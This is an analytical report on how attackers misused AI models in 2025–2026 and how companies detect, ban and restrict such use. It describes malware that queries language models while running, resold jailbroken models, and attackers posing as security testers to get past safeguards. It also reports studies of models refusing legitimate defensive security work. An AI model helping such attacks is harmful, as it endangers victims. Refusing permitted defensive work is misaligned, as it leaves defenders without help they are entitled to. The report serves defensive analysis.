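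The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They added the ratings rather than multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score ranks cases by how concerning they are and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

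Accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This is partly a result of the scoring, since a model working inside a real victim's network contributes more and can cause more damage, both of which raise the score. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk, explaining only about 7% of the variation in scores (r = 0.27). The Chinese espionage group from 2025 scored 100 while using 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group differed from those accounts because its software linked the techniques into a continuous attack, which ATT&CK has no category for.

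Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move by attackers towards more dangerous uses, and observed more searching for accounts inside networks and less basic tool-building. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding the riskier accounts relative to the low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, but possible for a company that was building new classifiers for those accounts.

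The most common techniques barely changed during the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. If many accounts scored close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a modest increase in scores could have moved a large share of accounts across it. The average score for each half would be more informative than the share of accounts above a boundary.

As with influence operations, investigators can study only what they catch, so the accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, or even of people who misuse Claude. Guru and colleagues also included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out people who asked one or two questions or whom Anthropic banned before they had done much. If Anthropic's classifiers are better at recognising malware than ordinary network administration, malware will look more common than it is. An attacker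 with several accounts would also be counted once for each account.

The study doesn't cover attackers who use open-weight models or no AI. It found that 69% of the banned accounts it examined used Claude to develop tools, but a company can't use that figure to estimate what share of the attackers it faces have done the same. Estimating that would require examining break-ins for signs of AI use, though an attacker who used a model only to prepare may leave none.

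## Attacks and malware examined by incident responders

Hacked companies and the investigators they hire can see the malware left behind, the data that was stolen and sometimes the attacker's server. They can also study attackers who use open-weight models, whose prompts no AI company sees. But a finished program rarely shows how its author wrote it. Responders have confirmed that attackers use AI-driven tools and malware against real organisations, mostly to do familiar tasks faster.

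### How investigators recognise AI

The firmest evidence is malware that contacts a language model while running, because its code contains the request to the model and usually an access key. An attacker's unprotected server can provide almost equally strong evidence. Google bases its case for the first fully automated attack on one such server. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the server held the attack software and data stolen from victims.

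Most malware never contacts a model, so investigators have to judge from its style whether a model helped write it. Model-written code tends to include thorough comments, which criminals have little reason to write. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined malware that Russian-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations and found whole blocks of code labelled in comments as doing nothing. It concluded that the hackers had probably asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious part. A related program contained 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

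As with AI-written articles, style alone proves little, and it can't show whether the model designed an attack or only wrote out someone else's design. Other traces can help, as with a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. The kit had the wordy log messages typical of AI-written code, but it also loaded pictures from Lovable, an AI service for building websites, which tied it to that particular product.

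### The first zero-day exploit linked to AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of a previously unknown flaw) that it believes was developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals, whom Google didn't name, had the exploit and were planning a mass attack together. It let an intruder skip two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The intruder still needed a valid password, so the exploit would have been most useful to criminals who had already stolen some.

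Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the two worked together to disrupt the plan. Google believes this "may have prevented" the exploit's use, but someone may already have used it quietly, or the plan might have failed anyway.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The script was full of textbook-style explanations and detailed help menus, and it included an official-looking severity score for the flaw that the model had apparently made up.

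The type of flaw was also consistent with the use of a language model. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input. This program had neither problem, but its developer had written in an exception that contradicted the program's security rule. Language models are fairly good at spotting such contradictions because they can infer what a developer meant the code to do.

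The public evidence that a model wrote the exploit is stronger than the evidence that a model discovered the flaw. Google had only the finished exploit, which would have looked much the same if a person had found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the script. Anthropic had better evidence about the Changsha group and the French-speaking hacktivist because it could watch Claude working on previously unknown flaws.

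### Malware that asks a model what to do

Ordinary malware contains its instructions, so vendors can update security products to recognise them. Since 2025, Google has found several malware families that get some of their instructions from a language model while they run.

| Malware | What it asked the model for | Model | Status, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code that antivirus software might miss | Gemini | Experimental |
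| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to collect documents and system information | Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model | Russian hackers used it against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and run a second program | Gemini | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap and swipe on a phone's screen | Gemini | Functioning Android malware, no victims named |
| QUIETVAULT | Help finding more passwords and keys on the computer | AI tools the victim had already installed | In use against victims |

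One version of PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished piece of malware, prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. But the author had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware couldn't break into a network or device.

PROMPTSTEAL matters more because APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it in a real operation. Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported it under the name LAMEHUG. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim made pictures, it sent prompts to the language model Qwen and ran the commands Qwen returned without checking them. Experienced spies could easily have written those commands themselves, so the model probably helped by varying the commands, which makes malware harder to recognise, rather than by giving the spies a new ability.

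Model refusals offer little protection against malware like HONESTCUE, which asked Gemini for code to download and run a file. Ordinary software does this too, and Google Threat Intelligence Group considers the request unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know where it came from. The code that Gemini returned ran in memory and left no file on the disk for an investigator to find. Google suspects that one person or a small group with modest skills was testing the idea.

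The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen along with a goal. Gemini returns the next gesture to perform. ESET had seen the malware use this method to keep itself running. Google later found that the operator could change the goal, so the method could work for other tasks. PROMPTSPY can also record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it. Google found no infected apps in its app store.

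Malware that depends on an outside model gives defenders somewhere to intervene. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. A company's security team can also look for programs that contact an AI service without an obvious reason, or search files for the malware's prompt, which often stays the same even when the model's answers change.

Attackers have several ways to avoid losing access to AI models. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new access key after the old one stops working. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and QUIETVAULT didn't need any because it used the victim's own AI tools. An attacker could also run an open-weight model on a private server, where no AI company could cut it off, although defenders could still block the server once they found it.

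Criminals have also exploited people's trust in chatbots. From December 2025, some got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to write realistic instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a harmful command as the solution. They published the conversations through the chatbots' own sharing feature and bought advertisements to attract readers. Anyone who followed the instructions on a Mac installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. The links led to well-known companies' websites, so victims had little reason to distrust them and web filters were unlikely to block them.

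### Spying on hotel guests

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published in July 2026, is the best outside support for one of Anthropic's espionage cases. Anthropic later reported that Russian operators linked to Midnight Blizzard had used Claude and broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had identified the same group by investigating the attacks on its victims.

Microsoft found that a branch of Midnight Blizzard had been tampering with traffic on hotel and similar Wi-Fi networks in several countries since early May. Some guests saw a fake update that installed malware, while others landed on pages designed to take over their Microsoft accounts. The malware could record keystrokes and use the computer's microphone and camera. Many of the affected networks shared equipment and management systems, so Microsoft suspected that the hackers had gained access to a common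 supplier. That fits Anthropic's account of break-ins at Wi-Fi companies. ReliaQuest, a security company, had described part of the campaign a week earlier and found it in conference centres too.

Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations but doesn't explain how it measured this. One clue was a password-stealing script whose comments explained each choice, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft says only that the author "might" have used AI to write it.

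Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its statement about AI may rest partly on their records. Its evidence of the break-ins and the malware is more independent. Microsoft saw the hackers revise the malware rapidly. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of agents that rebuilt the malware whenever security products recognised it, but people can also revise malware quickly.

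### What criminals sell each other

Criminals who can't build AI tools can try to buy them. Google, which tracks advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums, reported in November 2025 that this market had matured during the year. Sellers offered tools for writing malware, researching security flaws and making fake images to pass identity checks. They advertised almost every notable tool as useful for phishing. As with ordinary software, free versions carried advertisements and extra features required a subscription.

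An advertisement reflects what a seller thinks people will buy, so it doesn't show what the product can do. Xanthorox, for example, was advertised as a custom AI that ran privately on its own machines and could write malware and ransomware. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected by free open-source software. Its buyers were paying for access to jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Google shut down the accounts it found behind the service, and concluded in February 2026 that criminals were struggling to develop their own models.

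A service like Xanthorox needs a steady supply of API keys, which thieves take from badly secured AI software and resell. The key's owner then pays for the criminals' use. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed to have planted malicious code in several popular software projects. One was LiteLLM, which connects other programs to many AI companies' models and so handles these keys. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, worked on many break-ins that followed. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

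This evidence comes from sellers' claims and one company's investigations. It reveals little about what buyers think of these tools, how many stop using them, or whether criminals earn more with a resold jailbreak than with an ordinary chatbot.

### A free tool in many hands

By the second half of 2026, attackers had less need to pay for tools. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program that a developer released in July for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August. A user states a goal in plain language, and a group of AI agents tries to achieve it. ARTEX does not include a language model, so the user connects one.

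They preferred cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the FBI, these were capable enough and showed no noticeable safeguards when a user described the work as security testing. The spies who used Claude in 2025 had also falsely claimed to be doing security testing.

ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and staff apps. In South Korea, attackers used it against financial institutions and stole the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI warns that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. RAND's researchers had already reached much the same conclusion by testing Claude Code.

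CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. This is stronger evidence than an AI company's report on its own user accounts, because CISA dealt with the victims and does not sell AI models.

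### Why nobody can give a total

CISA has called AI attacks on federal and state agencies "numerous", but a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered them, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Greig notes that the Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture departments had all recently reported incidents, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI played a part in any of them. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that a second FBI notice, on 5 December, named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

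Even the figures for single cases are uncertain. The FBI's alert of 13 November states that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider, "enabled access" to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations. The version published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) states that the attack led to "attempted sign-ins" at those organisations. The second wording is safer to rely on, and it could mean that the attackers got into far fewer than 2,250 organisations.

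The FBI cites researchers who found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427, based on scans between June and late November. The larger figure covers a longer period, so the gap doesn't show that use grew fivefold. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and neither count includes panels that attackers have hidden properly.

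A useful breach statistic would also need a rule for what counts as AI-assisted. ITPro reports that Google's researchers now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If they are right, nearly all attacks would count as AI-assisted under a simple yes-or-no rule. Recording what the AI did, such as writing an email, choosing the next command or running the whole intrusion, would be more informative. Responders can often establish the last two from logs or a captured server, but an email polished by a chatbot may look like any other.

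Google found that disclosures of software flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Markovic. Attackers' use of AI may explain part of that rise, but how much is unclear, because defenders were also using AI to search their own software for flaws, and every flaw they reported added to the total.

### Is a faster attack a different attack?

Almost every responder agrees that the attackers' methods are old. CISA writes that the new tools don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues" (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Even in the hotel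 campaign, Microsoft considered the trick for taking over accounts "not fundamentally novel" apart from its setting.

<br>

If the methods are old, the usual advice to install updates, limit what is reachable from the internet and require strong authentication still applies. The FBI's alert lends this some support. In one set of intrusions, ARTEX tried several ways of moving to a network's most important servers, and ordinary security software on the machines blocked those attempts.

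The speed of the attacker and the defender can decide whether a defence works. Suppose a security team takes eight hours on average to act on an alert, and its response times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that it hasn't acted after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/8). An intruder who needs two days has about a 0.25% chance of finishing before the team acts, while one who uses the same technique and triggers the same alert but needs only three hours has a 69% chance. If software responds automatically within 15 minutes on average, the three-hour intruder's chance falls to almost zero.

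A similar race begins when a software update is released. If an organisation installs a fix 14 days after its release and attackers need 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for four days. If an automated system does that work in one day, the exposure lasts 13 days. The Russian-speaking hackers in Google's November report had built their system for this purpose.

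Speed also lets a small group attack more organisations. CyberInsider reported that the attacker in the six-hour password theft Google described in September had first broken into one organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others. Google's researchers told ITPro that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

The old advice is still right, but organisations have much less time to follow it, and those that rely on a person to read each alert are the most exposed. Fast attacks are easy to notice for now, but Google expects them to become harder to detect as the models improve, which would give defenders less warning.

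## What bans, monitoring and restricted access achieve

An AI company can stop people who hack networks or run fake news sites from using its models, but it can't repair the networks or take the sites offline. Companies watch for suspicious accounts, ban them, warn each other, and reserve their models' strongest cyber abilities for users who have verified their identity. These measures have interrupted many operations. But well-organised groups have returned through new or stolen accounts, and anyone can switch to an open-weight model that is four to seven months behind in cyber ability. The measures also block some security staff who defend against attacks.

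### Detecting behaviour

Some misuse looks harmless in each message, so companies also look for patterns across accounts. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and these invented people talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio profited from it.

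Even the number of requests from a fraudulent account can look normal. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts linked to proxy services, which relay requests and hide who sent them. It then tries to identify the organisation behind them and act against all the accounts together. If an account shows signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as Russia or Iran, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it.

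Investigators also turn an operation's habits into detection rules. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 accounts to come back, so it built detection around that operator's way of working. Such a rule works well against someone who reuses the same templates, but less well if they change them.

### Eleven false alarms for every real one

Malicious accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

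If a share π of accounts is malicious, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is π*s* / (π*s* + (1−π)*f*). This table shows how that share changes under different conditions.

| Condition | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
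| One-tenth as many false alarms | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Second, independent check that confirms 90% of malicious accounts and 1% of innocent ones | 81 | about 10 | 89% |
| Original detector, after a tip narrows the search to 1,000 accounts that include all 100 malicious ones | 90 | about 1 | 99% |

If the company banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban 11 innocent users for each malicious one. Spending half an hour reviewing each account first would take about 545 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, and malicious accounts could keep operating until reviewers reached them.

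A second check helps a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Professional penetration testers send prompts and run commands similar to an attacker's, so two automated checks could easily make the same error. Human reviewers can consider other evidence, such as the customer's employer or a contract for the work.

Companies can also block a single answer or ask for identification, which does less damage than a ban if the company is wrong about the user. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a blocked request doesn't by itself count as a violation under Anthropic's current usage policy.

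### What a tip can do

A good tip makes a search much more accurate by directing investigators to a group with a higher share of malicious accounts. After OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offending on its own platform, Anthropic found the Kenyan operator who wrote tweets in batches of 50 and banned the operator from Claude. The repeat offending suggests that OpenAI's earlier enforcement had not ended the activity. It isn't clear whether the operator moved to Claude because of that enforcement or had used both services all along.

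Companies also share findings with other businesses that can take action that they can't themselves. In the dating case, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps hid some functions from app store reviewers, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

Shared technical details can go out of date quickly. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that an internet address used in an attack may later belong to a harmless service, and advises organisations to check before blocking it. Descriptions of attackers' behaviour stay useful for longer, but they are harder to turn into automatic rules.

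Government review before a model's release can't replace this kind of sharing, because it can find weaknesses in the model but can't identify the people who later misuse it. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

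### When a ban comes too late

A ban does much more damage to an operation that needs the model every day, such as a site that publishes new articles around the clock, than to someone who has used the model to build software that runs without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

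In another surveillance case, a developer, probably an Israeli-Singaporean company, was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location and political views. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the developer had used the later stages of its system on real targets. This is a better result than in Mali, but the developer may have continued the project after the ban.

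### Where banned users go

The clearest evidence that users return after a ban comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to Alibaba, which used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Few propagandists or criminals could organise that many accounts, but they can buy access from the same kinds of proxy services.

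Resellers make it harder to know whom a ban affects. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning that account cut off all of them, but each could look for another reseller.

Bans are also awkward when an attacker uses a stolen API key, because the AI company has to disable a key that a legitimate customer's software may depend on. ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

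Some resellers steal from their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly connected buyers to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' real Anthropic logins. The group sold these to other resellers, which helped keep the market supplied with stolen accounts.

Attackers can avoid bans by running an open-weight model. The tools they connect to it are also hard to withdraw. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer of the attack framework ARTEX removed it from GitHub after criminals and state hackers used it. The FBI found that it was still spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

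Bans can still hinder attackers. Finding new accounts takes time and money, and switching to another model may produce worse results. But no public study has tracked how many banned users come back, move elsewhere or give up, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Two recent comparisons give similar estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

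An older level of ability can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

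Price can also make a weaker model attractive. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Still, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". An attacker who loses access to those models therefore loses some capability, at least for a few months.

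### Why were there no Fable cases?

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of it involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, which are Anthropic's most capable, except for one distillation case. The company found no malicious cyber activity on either.

Stronger safeguards may be part of the explanation. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities before it released GLM-5.3. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees give up and switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. This is unusually direct evidence of why someone changed models. But Zhipu needed many good answers for training, so the same safeguards may do less to deter a hacker, who may need only a few.

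Limited access could produce the same result. Mythos was never open to the general public. Fable 5 was available for about three days in June, before the government's order took it offline, and again from 1 July, in total roughly a quarter of the nine months the report covers. If the report's five main cyber operations and nine influence operations were spread evenly over that period, and one in five would have used Fable whenever it was available, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the 14 used it.

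Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier does not trigger its alert, so the most successful attackers could be the hardest to detect. When Fable's safeguards block a request, a weaker Opus model can answer it, so misuse that began on Fable could also appear in the report as misuse of Opus, depending on how Anthropic counts such cases.

Fable's short period of availability is enough to explain why there are no cases involving it, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about its safeguards. Zhipu's retreat is better evidence that the safeguards hinder at least some users. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many malicious requests it blocks on each model, relative to that model's total use. A high rate on Fable would suggest that its safeguards explain the lack of cases, while a very low rate would suggest that attackers had hardly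 tried to misuse it. The figures would not include attacks that Anthropic failed to detect.

### What refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused legitimate security work. It analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was defensive, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

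| Type of defensive work | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests from students who explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% from those who didn't. When the researchers removed the explanation from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. There is some reason to distrust such claims, since the spies who used Claude in 2025 also posed as security testers, but the result is that an honest explanation makes a refusal more likely.

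The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of permission. The published percentages imply that this group had only about ten requests, so the exact rate means little. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals, so the totals are higher than the number of outright refusals. All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current products.

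More recent evidence is anecdotal but shows that the problem persists. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes a coding session in which Opus 5.5 stopped an answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. According to the notice, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. They examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.

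In November, a developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in their own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, but a filter can't determine who owns the code.

### Vetted access

Vetted access is an attempt to solve this problem by checking the person as well as the request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models "block most cyber work". Approved security professionals face fewer blocks, under one of three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, which covers defensive work, while organisations can also apply for levels that allow more offensive testing.

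OpenAI has a similar scheme, with "Blue" and "Red" levels and a model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that is available only to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In its first trusted-access programme, OpenAI prohibited even approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. OpenAI says it also gave an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and UK government testing institutes to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards.

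The main argument for vetting is that it lets a company check facts that a prompt can't prove, such as whether a client has agreed to a security test. An approved user whose identity the company knows also has more to lose from misuse than someone who signed up with a disposable email address.

However, identity is a poor guide to intentions. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had robbed and extorted. If the claim is true, that person had the kind of record that might impress a reviewer. Criminals can also steal an approved user's access, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. It therefore requires approved users to replace their API keys at least every seven days.

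Honest applicants have to give up some privacy. Individuals must show official photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain and monitor their traffic, which can include details of unfixed flaws in their own products. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest level of access within two days, but decisions on the level for offensive testing can take up to two weeks.

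Restricting access by nationality is much cruder. The US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that security experts wanted the ban lifted. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research behind the order and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

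Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have left governments unable to keep powerful offensive abilities away from malicious users. That is probably right over a year or more, but estimates of the gap between open-weight and restricted models suggest that defenders with vetted access can still get a head start of several months. An organisation planning to search its software for flaws would lose little of that time by waiting two weeks for access. One that is already under attack can't wait even two days, so it would need to have applied beforehand.
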